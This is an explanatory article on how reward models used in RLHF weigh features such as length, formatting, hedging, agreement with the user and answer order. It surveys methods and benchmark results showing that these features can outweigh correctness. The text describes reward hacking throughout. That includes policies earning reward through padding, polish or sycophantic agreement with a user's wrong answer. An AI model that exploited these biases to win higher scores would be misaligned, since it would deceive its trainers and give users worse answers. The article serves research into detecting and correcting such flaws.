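# Uneven sensitivity of reward models to input features, and how it leads to reward hacking

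## What is a reward model, and what does it mean for it to be sensitive to a feature?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, a prediction of how much people would like the answer. Developers use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to write answers that score highly. The reward model replaces the human grader because even a small research run can involve some 300,000 answers, far more than anyone wants to grade by hand.

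The score may depend strongly on some features of an answer, such as length or formatting, and weakly on others, such as correctness. Training then pushes the language model towards whatever raises the score most. Papers on the problem rarely use the phrase "uneven sensitivity" and instead use the terms "reward model bias", "reliance", "spurious features" or "feature imprint".

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) makes the case for separating learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it. A reward model learns the first from people's feedback, and reinforcement learning handles the second. This approach assumes that judging a result is usually easier than producing it. Because the objective sits in a separate network, researchers can examine it if they are worried about what the system is optimising for. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement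 Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes current practice, in which developers first fine-tune a model on example answers, then on preferences, and then by reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result. Reward models are used mainly in the preference stage, which largely concerns style and other qualities that are hard to quantify.

### From pairs of answers to a score

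The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the one that a person (or another AI model) preferred. To get from these choices to a score, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden strength and that the chance of winning a comparison depends on the gap between the two scores:

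P(y1 preferred to y2) = σ(r(x,y1) − r(x,y2)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, y1 and y2 are the answers, and r is the score. The function σ turns any gap into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the labels in the data as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising

loss = −log σ(r(x,y_chosen) − r(x,y_rejected)).

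The loss is 0.13 when the chosen answer scores two points higher than the rejected one, 0.69 when the scores tie, and 2.13 when the chosen answer scores two points lower. Lambert points out that only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every score would not change any probability.

The network itself usually starts life as a language model. It processes the prompt and answer token by token (a token is a word or part of one), and at the last token it holds a hidden state h, a list of numbers that encodes the text so far. In Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available reward model, the list has 4,096 entries. A language model would turn them into probabilities for the next token. In a reward model, a linear layer with a single output takes over that position:

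r(x,y) = w · h(x,y) + b

The model's last step multiplies each entry of h by the matching entry of w and sums the products. The constant b cancels in any comparison, and many papers leave it out. All the nonlinear computation happens earlier, in producing h. The entries of w do not correspond one by one to features like length, and a single feature may be spread over thousands of them.

### Two ways of using the score

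The first use is training. The language model, or policy, is a probability distribution π over answers to a prompt, and developers adjust it to maximise

average score − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The reference policy π_ref is the model before this stage, and the KL divergence measures how far π has moved from it. The coefficient β sets how heavily the objective penalises this divergence, so a smaller β means stronger optimisation. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) uses this convention. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses 1/β as the coefficient instead, so a larger β in that paper means stronger optimisation.

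Under this objective, the size of the scores matters as well as their order. Lamparth and colleagues note that multiplying every score by c has the same effect as dividing β by c. Two reward models that rank every pair of answers identically can therefore produce different policies, and a benchmark that counts only how often a reward model picks the better answer cannot detect the difference between them.

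Best-of-n sampling needs no further training. The policy writes n answers, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so doubling them all changes nothing, and n rather than β sets the optimization pressure. KL divergence from the original policy can measure the pressure from both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, drew up to 256 answers per prompt and used the known bound log n − (n−1)/n for the KL divergence that selection causes, which is about 4.5 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) at n = 256. They ran best-of-n alongside reinforcement learning because it only picks among answers the policy already writes, so it exposes the reward model's bias before any policy has learned to exploit it.

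### Proxy, true and gold reward

The true reward is how well an answer meets the designers' goals. Nobody observes it directly, so the reward model's score serves as a proxy. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) call the difference between the two the proxy gap. They trace reward hacking to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

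Definitions of reward hacking differ in how much damage they require. A strict definition, which the survey takes from Skalse and colleagues, applies only when optimising the proxy lowers the true reward. A wider one counts any gain in proxy reward that does not improve the true reward, even if the true reward only levels off. The wider definition suits the experiments better, since a policy can earn reward for padding without its answers getting worse in other respects.

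Experimenters check the proxy against a stronger reward model or judge, whose score they call the gold reward. For example, Wang, Du and colleagues built their proxies on models of one to two billion parameters and used the average score of two 8-billion-parameter reward models as the gold reward. The two gold models agreed on 91.4% of 444 calibration pairs, and two judge models from an unrelated family agreed with the gold reward on 85.4% and 86.4%. The gold reward is therefore decent evidence, but it has errors of its own, and such an experiment won't reveal a weakness that the proxy and gold models share.

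### Three meanings of "sensitive"

The claim that a reward model is sensitive to length could refer to a regression coefficient, a causal effect or a slope inside the network, and these can differ for the same model.

For a regression coefficient, a researcher collects many scored answers, records their features and fits

r ≈ a + β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + …

These β's are unrelated to the KL coefficient. The coefficient on length is the expected difference in score between answers that differ by one unit of length and match on every other feature in the list. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) estimated such coefficients for a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project, on a dataset of 160,800 preference pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 Turbo labeled the texts for 19 features. With the other features equal, harmless text scored 2.09 points higher than harmful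 text, and eloquent text scored 0.81 points higher than text that was not eloquent. *SEAL* calls these coefficients the feature imprint.

The regression controls only for the features in its list. If longer answers also tend to be better organised, and organisation is not in the list, the coefficient for length will include the effect of organisation. The coefficients also depend on which answers are used to fit the regression. Lamparth and colleagues, who call these coefficients linear reliance, stress that they describe a reward model together with a list of features and a distribution of answers. Fitting the same regression to answers from a different policy changes the coefficients, even if the reward model stays the same.

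The causal effect of a feature is the change in score when that feature of an answer changes and nothing else does. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the average of R(x, y with the feature) − R(x, y without it), where the two versions of y are otherwise identical. In the paper's example, the negative texts in a dataset happen to contain more typos, so a comparison of average scores shows a large effect of sentiment even for a reward model that reacts only to typos. The causal definition rules this out, but pairs that differ in only one feature hardly exist. For example, it is difficult to make an answer 200 words longer without adding any content. Adding a feature where it is absent may also change the score by a different amount than removing it where it is present.

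A reward model's score is a linear function of its final hidden state h, with weight vector w. Suppose a unit vector v represents a feature such as agreement with the user. Moving h a distance α along v changes the score by α(w · v), so w · v is the model's sensitivity to that direction. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) use the same quantity in *HARVE* to look for the part of w that lies along directions linked to reward hacking. In earlier layers, the score is no longer a linear function of the activations, so sensitivity is measured by a directional derivative instead. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) gives a version of this for classifiers.

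In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) measured such slopes on the Skywork model by adding multiples of six concept directions to its activations. The score changed almost linearly, with slopes from +0.711 for hedging to +1.002 for agreement. Dividing each slope by the cosine between its direction and w gives a value between 2.8 and 3.0. The formula predicts this near-constant ratio if each slope is the length of w times that cosine.

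It is much less certain that the directions represent what their names suggest. Confidence and hedging are near opposites, yet both had positive slopes, so the directions probably share some other component. When Nadaf changed the text instead of the activations, the Skywork model gave lower scores to the more confident and more sycophantic versions (sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear). That test used two pairs of answers per feature, too few to draw conclusions about the model, but it is a reason not to treat a slope as a causal effect, since even the sign may differ.

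### Why weights need a common scale

Whichever meaning we use, the measured sensitivity depends on the feature's units. Suppose a regression shows that a reward model's score rises by 0.002 points per word of length and by 0.8 points for a correct answer. Correctness then seems to count 400 times as much as length. If we measure length in hundreds of words instead, the length coefficient for the same reward model becomes 0.2, and correctness seems to count only four times as much.

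The usual remedy is to multiply each coefficient by the standard deviation of its feature, which gives the effect of a typical variation in that feature. If answer lengths have a standard deviation of 150 words and half of the answers are correct, the effect is 0.3 for length and 0.4 for correctness.

| Unit for each feature | Length | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| One word; correct or not | 0.002 | 0.8 |
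| One hundred words; correct or not | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| One standard deviation, half the answers correct | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| One standard deviation, 90% of the answers correct | 0.3 | 0.24 |

In *Scaling regression inputs by dividing by two standard deviations*, Gelman (2007) recommends two standard deviations as the unit, because a yes-or-no feature that splits the data evenly then keeps its original coefficient. Using this unit would double both entries in the third row without changing their ratio.

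*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures length in characters and paragraphing in line breaks, so comparing their raw coefficients would be meaningless. Standardised coefficients can be compared, but they are only meaningful along with the set of answers used to compute them. In the last row of the table, nearly all answers are correct, so correctness varies little, its standardised weight shrinks, and length overtakes it.

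Scores from different reward models must also be put in a common unit before they can be compared. On helpfulness pairs, Nadaf found that the average gap between the better and worse answer was 6.4 points for Skywork and 0.08 for ArmoRM, another open reward model. The slope for agreement was about 300 times larger on Skywork, but the difference in units accounts for a factor of 80, so the real difference is perhaps four times. Wang, Du and colleagues standardize the scores by subtracting the mean of each reward model's scores on a shared set of answers and dividing by their standard deviation.

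### Unequal weights and mistaken weights

When features and scores are on the same scale, almost any reward model weighs some features more than others. This is not a fault in itself, since few people would want eloquence to count as much as harmlessness. The coefficients of 2.09 and 0.81 in Revel and colleagues may be a flaw or what the developers hoped for. The regression alone cannot show which, because it estimates how much each feature affects the score, not how much it should.

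The right weights are the ones that the true reward gives to the same features. We can write the proxy as w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … and the true reward as w₁\*f₁ + w₂\*f₂ + …, where each w is now the weight on a whole feature. The proxy's weights are unequal if w₁ differs from w₂. They are mistaken if they differ from the true weights by more than a common positive factor, since multiplying all the weights by such a factor changes only the strength of the optimisation. A reward model with equal weights on correctness and length would be badly mistaken if people cared about correctness but not length.

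A reward model should give zero weight to features that make no difference to the true reward. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) defines a robust reward model as one whose score does not change with these features. Deciding which features belong in this group is hard. Length, for example, often carries useful content, so a reward model that gave longer answers higher scores only because they explained more would be working correctly. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires only that length make no difference between equally correct answers. A model fails this standard if it penalises a correct answer for being wordy or if it favours padding.

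Sometimes no single weight for a feature is right. Fein and colleagues argue that a reward model able to judge a question should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and a direct wrong answer last. In this ranking, hedging lowers the score of a correct answer and raises the score of a wrong one. A weighted sum with one fixed coefficient for hedging cannot produce that order, so a single weight for a feature is at best an average over different situations.

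A mismatch can also arise when the reward model gives too little weight to a feature that matters, even if it rewards no spurious feature. Suppose people give correctness a weight of 2 and clarity a weight of 1, while the reward model gives them 0.5 and 1. People would prefer a correct but clumsy answer to a clear but wrong one, by 2 to 1, but the reward model would score the wrong answer higher, by 1 to 0.5. Wang, Du and colleagues found something similar when they gave language models factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. Replies that adopted the error got about the same proxy scores as replies that did not (between 0.21 standard deviations lower and 0.18 higher), but their gold reward scores were 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower.

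## How can a reward model's sensitivity be measured?

To find a mismatch like this, a researcher must first estimate how strongly the reward model responds to each feature. One method is regression, which needs only a set of answers with scores and labels. Researchers can also rewrite answers, set one feature against another in matched pairs, or look inside the network.

### Regression on labeled features

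Revel and colleagues used regression to see how training on one preference dataset changes a reward model. They compared two OpenAssistant models of 435 million parameters. Both were trained on three datasets covering tasks such as summarising, and one was also trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness pairs. They ran the regression on those pairs, using 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were the values the dataset was supposed to teach. The other 17, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, were features a model might pick up by accident.

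For each answer in pair i, they fitted

r = αᵢ + β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + … + error,

where each f is 1 if the text has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Both answers in a pair share the constant αᵢ, so it cancels when we subtract one equation from the other, and the β's reflect only differences within pairs. A prompt on which every answer scores highly cannot distort them.

Without the Anthropic data, the coefficient on harmlessness was −0.85 instead of 2.09, and the one on eloquence was 1.40 instead of 0.81. The two models' scores span similar ranges (about 14 and 15 points), so comparing their coefficients is reasonable.

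The estimates depend on the accuracy of the labels. GPT-4 Turbo labeled 73% of the pairs as having no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness, so the coefficients for those two features depend mostly on the remaining 27%. Some labels also changed when another language model did the labeling. Revel and colleagues drop any feature that the other features predict too well (an R² above 0.8), because its effect cannot be separated from the effects of the others.

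They also used a language model to change the tone of a random 1% of the pairs while keeping the meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human choices fell from 74% to 71%, and the odds of losing agreement were 13% higher when the preferred text became less positive. So the reward model probably reacts to sentiment itself, at least a little.

Lamparth and colleagues give the general formula for these coefficients, the linear reliance:

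g = E[ΦΦᵀ]⁻¹ E[Φr]

Here Φ is the column of feature values for an answer, r is its score, and E is the average over some set of answers. E[Φr] measures how each feature is associated with the score, and the inverse matrix corrects for associations among the features. If Φ includes a constant, this is ordinary least squares.

The formula also shows why g depends on the set of answers. Write the score as r = wᵀΦ + u, where w is a fixed set of weights and u is everything they leave out. Substituting this into the definition gives

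g = w + E[ΦΦᵀ]⁻¹ E[Φu].

The second term is zero only if u is unrelated to every listed feature in that set of answers. Suppose a reward model gives one point for headings and ignores everything else, and the regression's only listed feature is whether an answer is long. The coefficient on length is 0 if half of the long answers and half of the short ones have headings, but 1 if all of the long answers and none of the short ones do.

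Curvature has a similar effect. Suppose a reward model adds one point per 100 words up to 300 words and nothing after that. The table shows the regression slope for three sets of answers.

| Lengths of the answers (words) | Scores | Slope per hundred words |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 200, 300 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 |
| 200, 300, 400 | 2, 3, 3 | 0.5 |
| 300, 400, 500 | 3, 3, 3 | 0 |

If a policy learned to write longer answers during training, its answers would move down this table, and the slope from the first row would soon no longer describe how its reward changes with length.

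Lamparth and colleagues also point out that adding a constant to the scores of all answers to one prompt can change g, even though it changes neither the ranking of those answers nor the policy that training should produce. They offer a version of g that stays the same when such a constant is added. The pair constants αᵢ in the regression by Revel and colleagues solve the same problem.

### Rewriting an answer to change one attribute

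A causal estimate needs pairs of answers that differ in only one attribute. To create them, Reber and colleagues ask GPT-4o to change that attribute and nothing else, but it also makes other changes, such as correcting typos regardless of the request. If we compare the original with the rewrite, we mistake the effect of the corrected typos for an effect of the attribute.

Their solution is to have GPT-4o rewrite its first rewrite to switch the attribute back, then compare the two rewrites, which have the same polish. In one example, ArmoRM scored an untidy answer about solid-state drives at 0.134, GPT-4o's longer rewrite at 0.174, and its shortened version of that rewrite at 0.163. Comparing the original with the first rewrite puts the effect of length at 0.040, while comparing the two rewrites puts it at 0.010.

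The argument for why this works divides an answer's properties into the target attribute W, properties Z that rewriting never touches, and properties ξ that it may alter. It makes two assumptions:

- The alterations to ξ follow the same distribution whichever way GPT-4o switches the attribute.
- The score is a sum, R₁(W, Z) + R₂(ξ), so the alterations add the same amount whatever the attribute.

The expected difference between the two rewrites is then

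[R₁(1, Z) + E R₂(ξ)] − [R₁(0, Z) + E R₂(ξ)] = R₁(1, Z) − R₁(0, Z),

which is the causal effect of the attribute. With a single rewrite, the original's own R₂(ξ) stays in the comparison and doesn't cancel.

Reber and colleagues tested the method on a property that should not affect the score, whether a film review begins with a vowel, so the correct estimate was zero. They put typos into the reviews that did. One of these reviews scored −7.6. It scored −5.6 after GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, and still −5.6 after a second rewrite restored the opening vowel. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that the vowel lowers the score by two points, while comparing the two rewrites gives zero. Over the whole dataset, the single-rewrite estimate and the simple comparison of averages both moved further from zero as the share of misspelt words rose, while the double-rewrite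 estimate stayed close to it.

In another test, they replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier, for which length should hardly matter, and selected sets of reviews in which length was increasingly correlated with positive sentiment. As the correlation grew, the simple comparison showed a growing effect of length and the single rewrite showed an increasingly negative effect, while the double rewrite showed almost no effect.

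On real reward models, the simple comparison gave much larger effects than the double rewrite for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that naive evaluation may account for much of the reported length bias. In the example about solid-state drives, however, the shortened version still explains a point that the original only lists. If GPT-4o often fails to remove all the length it added, the double rewrite will underestimate the effect of length.

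The method also needs an attribute that a rewriter can switch. For example, a neutral question about folding clothes has no clear sentiment to switch, and two rewrites turned it into a question about whether the clothes should be "frustratingly square". There is no objective test of whether a rewrite is good enough, so researchers have to read samples and adjust the rewriting instructions.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) combines double rewriting with human judgments of the same pairs to check whether an effect is as large as it should be. Its skew rate is how often the model prefers the version with more of a feature, such as jargon. Its miscalibration rate is how much the model's preferences differ from those of the human majority. If a model chose the version with more jargon in 70% of pairs and people chose it in 40%, the model would be overvaluing jargon.

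### Matched pairs that set style against correctness

Another approach is to compare responses where two features, such as correctness and length, favor different answers. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao et al., 2024) gives an example with three statements about Schrödinger's cat. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave 4.48 to a correct statement that the cat illustrates quantum superposition. It gave 4.47 to the same statement with "superposition" replaced by "entanglement", which makes it false, and 4.66 to a longer version of the false statement. The error lowered the score by 0.01, while the extra clause raised it by 0.19.

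RM-Bench extends this idea to 1,327 prompts about general knowledge, code, mathematics and safety. For the knowledge questions, GPT-4o writes a correct answer and then, given a jailbreak prompt, inserts factual errors into it. People check both versions. For code and mathematics, GPT-4o answers each question several times, and automatic checks identify a right and a wrong attempt. The safety pairs contrast suitable and unsuitable responses, such as refusing a harmful request and complying with it. GPT-4o writes both responses in each pair, except for the harmful replies, which come from an uncensored model. When both responses have the same writer, a reward model can't succeed just by recognising the style of a stronger one.

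Each answer then appears in three styles. The original is detailed and uses Markdown formatting, such as headings and lists. GPT-4o removes the formatting to make a plain version, then summarises that to make a concise one. Pairing each version of the correct answer with each version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. Three are easy (the correct answer has the richer style), three are normal (the styles match) and three are hard (the wrong answer has the richer style).

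Let c be the average number of points a reward model gives for correctness and s the average number it gives for the richer style. The correct answer leads by about c + s in the easy split, c in the normal split and c − s in the hard split. If style has no effect, accuracy should be the same in all three. If s is greater than c, the model will usually score the wrong answer higher in the hard split.

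In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B, an open language model, as a baseline for later corrections. The table compares its accuracy with that of two models from the original benchmark.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 42.4 points |
| Gemma 2 9B baseline | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 45.2 points |
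| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | −11.9 points |

The Gemma figures are averages over five training runs, with standard deviations of at most 1.2 points, so the gap is not due to one unusual run. For Skywork, a rough estimate comes from assuming that the correct answer's lead is normally distributed with the same spread in each split. Then c and s are both about 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations, so the richer style raised the score about as much as being correct did. SOLAR has the best hard accuracy in the table, but only because it gives the richer style lower scores, so high hard accuracy alone is not evidence that a reward model is insensitive to style.

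A small gap isn't evidence of this either. If c were 3 standard deviations and s stayed the same, accuracy would be about 99% even in the hard split, and the gap would almost disappear. The benchmark measures the effect of style relative to that of correctness, and it records only which answer scores higher, not by how much.

Style also combines length, detail and formatting. All three change between concise knowledge answers, which average 40 tokens, and wrong answers with Markdown, which average 489. Comparing the plain and Markdown versions isolates formatting somewhat better. The normal split isn't perfectly matched in length either, since the plain, detailed answers to knowledge questions average 351 tokens when correct and 406 when wrong.

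### Finding a direction in the hidden state

With access to the network, researchers can look for a feature in the final hidden state h. They take answers with and without the feature, average the hidden states of each group, and scale the difference to length 1:

v = (h̄₊ − h̄₋) / ‖h̄₊ − h̄₋‖

Fein and colleagues find a length direction from correct answers to school mathematics problems, some verbose (477 words on average) and others concise (171 words). To find a hedging direction, they use pairs of answers that are identical except that one begins with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure".

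Because the score is linear in h, the model's sensitivity w · v follows from a simple identity:

w · (h̄₊ − h̄₋) = r̄₊ − r̄₋

The weight along v is therefore the average score gap between the two groups, divided by the distance between their average hidden states. If verbose answers score 0.6 points lower on average and the average hidden states are 20 units apart, w · v is −0.03. This number reflects the causal effect of verbosity only to the extent that the paired answers differ in nothing else. The method also gives researchers a direction that they can look for in new answers or remove from the reward head.

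In *HARVE*, Liu and colleagues compared good answers with "hacked" versions containing a deliberate flaw, and computed the cosine between w and the shift from good to hacked. Averaged over eight reward models, it was −0.05 for all pairs and +0.24 for the pairs in which the model preferred the hacked answer. They conclude that the second set better isolates what the model rewards. But the identity guarantees a positive cosine for pairs selected because the hacked answer scores higher, so only the cosine's size is informative.

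It is also hard to know what a direction represents. Liu and colleagues built a style direction from the longest and shortest quarters of a set of answers. In their pairs of good and hacked answers, movement along this direction had an average correlation of only 0.20 with the difference in length. They infer that the direction captures elaboration and polish more than length. That may be right, but they had kept the two answers in most pairs to nearly the same length, which by itself lowers the correlation.

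Some features may not correspond to a single direction. Fein and colleagues found that removing one direction reduced biases about length, hedging and answer position but did not work well for sycophancy. A reward model could therefore have a weight near zero along a supposed sycophancy direction and still be sensitive to sycophancy.

### Choosing a measurement

If regression and rewriting give different estimates of a feature's effect, a likely reason is that the regression left out another feature that tends to occur with it. The causal estimate from rewriting then better reflects what the reward model responds to, but the correlation can still matter for training. For example, if a policy uses headings mostly in long answers, picking the answers that score highest under the reward model that rewards only headings will also pick longer ones, even though length has no causal effect on the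 score.

Most of these methods can only find features that someone thought to test. *BiasReducer* (2026), for example, tests seven: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead has a language model compare a higher-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one and suggest behaviours that might explain the gap. The method then adds each behaviour to the lower-scoring answer, removes it from the higher-scoring one, and checks whether the scores change as expected.

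Across three reward models, only 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's suggestions passed both tests. Smaller models that He and colleagues trained on the test results reached 38% to 48%. Most plausible explanations of a score failed, which is a good reason not to trust an explanation before testing it with an intervention. Each test uses a single rewrite, which could also polish the text in general. This would help a behaviour pass the test that adds it but make it more likely to fail the test that removes it, so requiring both gives some protection.

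Sparse autoencoders are used instead to find features inside the network. They express each hidden state as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. *SAFER* (2025) uses one to find safety-related features in a trained reward model. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) places the reward head on the autoencoder's features, so that each score can be traced to them. Both methods can find features that nobody listed beforehand, but someone still has to interpret each one.

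The results above come from fixed collections of answers, and a trained policy may write quite different ones. Researchers can repeat the regression on the policy's own answers, or use them as the starting point for rewrites. Lamparth and colleagues prove that tests on a fixed collection cannot by themselves show that a correction has worked.

Such tests may still help predict how well policies trained on a reward model will perform. Liu, Yao and colleagues compared four reward models with the policies trained on them and found a correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench accuracy and the policies' performance on mathematics, code and safety tasks (p = 0.07). For RewardBench, an earlier benchmark that doesn't control for style, the correlation was 0.21 (p = 0.51). Both figures are imprecise because they come from only four reward models, all from one family.

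## Which features do reward models overvalue, and which do they miss?

In tests from 2025 and 2026, nearly every reward model marked down correct answers that opened by admitting uncertainty, and many scored a mistake above the right answer if the user had suggested the mistake. Wrong answers also often scored higher than correct ones when they were more polished. But the effect of length varied, with longer answers scoring higher on some models and lower on others. Most models also had some weakness that others lacked, such as accepting invented court cases.

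Fein and colleagues made the widest range of measurements, testing five reward models. Four were at or near the top of the leaderboard for RewardBench 2, a general benchmark, with accuracies of 70% to 89%. Three of these are from the Skywork V2 series and one is from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI). The fifth, a 2023 OpenAssistant model based on the language model DeBERTa, scored 26%, and its results mainly show how older reward models behaved.

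### Length and formatting

To test for length bias, Fein and colleagues reused the mathematics answers from which they had derived their length direction. They paired a wrong answer with either the concise correct answer or the padded one. The wrong answer was about as long as the concise correct answer. If padding made no difference, a model would pick the correct answer equally often in both cases.

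| Reward model | Correct answer concise | Correct answer padded | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 points |
| Skywork V2 Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 points |
| Skywork V2 Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 points |
| Skywork V2 Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 points |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 points |

DeBERTa could not tell correct answers from incorrect ones when their lengths were similar, so its 83.7% comes almost entirely from favoring longer answers. The newer models favor shorter answers, apparently because their developers went too far in curating the training data to remove the preference for long ones. Part of the penalty for longer answers may be fair, though, because a Llama model with 8 billion parameters wrote the padded versions, and any mistakes it added should lower their scores.

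On RewardBench 2, the newer models' scores rise with answer length, with rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.47 (DeBERTa's is 0.61). But this comparison mixes answers to different prompts, and the longer answers may score higher because they are better. Among 64 answers to the same open-ended request, the average correlation for the newer models was only −0.06 to +0.13. Whether a current reward model appears to have a length bias therefore depends on which answers are compared.

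*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* compared reward models' choices with people's for five features, using 100 pairs of answers for each. The four reward models, all trained on an earlier Skywork dataset, strongly favoured lists, but so did people, and the models disagreed with people on only about 15% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than half, which is worse than chance. (A vague answer about exercise names many general benefits, while a specific one explains that it reduces visceral fat and so lowers inflammation.) Across all five features, the average correlation between an answer having more of the feature and being chosen was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people.

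*BiasReducer* has more recent figures, based on votes from Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers. On pairs in which the longer, more heavily formatted answer lost the vote, five reward models agreed with the voters 20%, 23%, 34%, 36% and 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even a good reward model would do worse than usual on these pairs, because people often like longer answers and some of the votes against them were probably careless, but that doesn't explain why the models differ by as much as 31 points on the same pairs.

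### Hedging and agreement with the user

Fein and colleagues tested hedging by adding a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to answers to questions from four benchmarks. When the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was direct, reward model accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 points. Skywork V2 Llama 8B, the leading model on RewardBench 2, scored the hedged correct answer higher on only 26.5% of the mathematics questions.

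Ideally, a reward model would penalise hedging only when it can recognise the answer as correct. Skywork V2 Llama 8B penalised it almost regardless of whether it could. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored the direct version of the correct answer above the hedged version in 99.7% of the questions it got right and 98.6% of those it got wrong. AllenAI's model came much closer to the ideal on PlausibleQA, where the figures were 84.6% and 23.5%, but on the other three benchmarks it scored the direct version higher in at least 82% of the questions it got wrong.

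Tests with explicit statements of confidence gave similar results. The researchers added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to each correct answer and recorded which label scored best. The preferred label should be higher for questions the reward model can answer. The correlation between the preferred label and the reward model's ability to answer was 0.35 for the best model, 0.07 for Skywork V2 Qwen 0.6B and zero for DeBERTa.

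The sycophancy test included a suggested answer in the user's message. It used only questions that the reward model got right when the user suggested nothing, so a lack of knowledge cannot explain the errors. The table shows the results and the penalty for hedging.

| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | Agreement with a wrong suggestion | Agreement with a right suggestion |
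|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9.4 points | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork V2 Qwen 0.6B | 30.6 points | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork V2 Qwen 8B | 23.1 points | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork V2 Llama 8B | 27.1 points | 31% | 89% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 22.6 points | 58% | 99.6% |

An ideal model would accept no wrong suggestions and every right one, giving 0% and 100% in the last two columns. DeBERTa agreed about equally often with right and wrong suggestions. It is a weak model, and some of its original correct answers were probably lucky guesses. Those reasons don't explain the result for AllenAI's model, which followed nearly every right suggestion and more than half of the wrong ones. The subject also matters. Skywork V2 Llama 8B accepted 51% of the wrong suggestions in mathematics but only 12% on PlausibleQA.

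On average, the reward models in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* did not overvalue flattery. They chose the more flattering answer slightly less often than people did, but they disagreed with people on 41% of individual pairs. Three proprietary language models acting as judges chose the flattering answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. Experiments that use such judges as the gold reward could therefore inherit a bias toward flattery.

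### Answer order and familiar writing styles

The order in which a question listed its options affected which one scored highest in all five models that Fein and colleagues tested, though it should not. DeBERTa favoured the last option, while the newer models favoured the first over the last. The effect was largest in mathematics, where the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions was 8 to 28 points, compared with 1 to 5 points for the newer models on MMLU. Developers rarely use reward models on multiple-choice questions, but the bias also appeared when the options were part of an ordinary sentence. Skywork V2 Llama 8B's accuracy on mathematics questions in this format differed by 24 points depending on whether the correct option came first or last.

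The researchers also tested whether reward models give higher scores to the writing style of particular language models. For 4,800 answers, they compared the probability one language model assigned to each text with the median from nine others, then correlated the result with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, equivalent to about 1% of the variation in the ranking of scores. But text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored higher with all five reward models, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.37. Text typical of the older Llama 2 models scored lower with the three Skywork models and higher with DeBERTa.

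This could be a bias towards familiar phrasing, as Fein and colleagues suggest. But text that resembles Qwen2.5's writing may also be better, since Qwen2.5 is the newer model. The test did not hold quality constant, so it is weaker evidence than the tests of hedging and answer order.

Lamparth and colleagues list several other reported biases, including sensitivity to prefixes and redundant whitespace, and a tendency to reward invented supporting details.

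### Errors, omissions and irrelevant answers

Reward models can also give too little weight to substance, depending on the kind of mistake. Liu and colleagues tested eight open reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, on the hard comparisons from RM-Bench, in which the wrong answer has the richer style. When the right response was to refuse a request, every model preferred the refusal in at least 88% of comparisons. In the chat category, seven of the eight preferred the correct answer in less than a third of comparisons. For code, the models preferred the correct answer in 25% to 52% of comparisons.

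A large difference in substance can outweigh style in a reward model's score. Refusing a request changes the whole answer, but a factual error may change only one word, so the error is easier for the model to miss and for style to outweigh.

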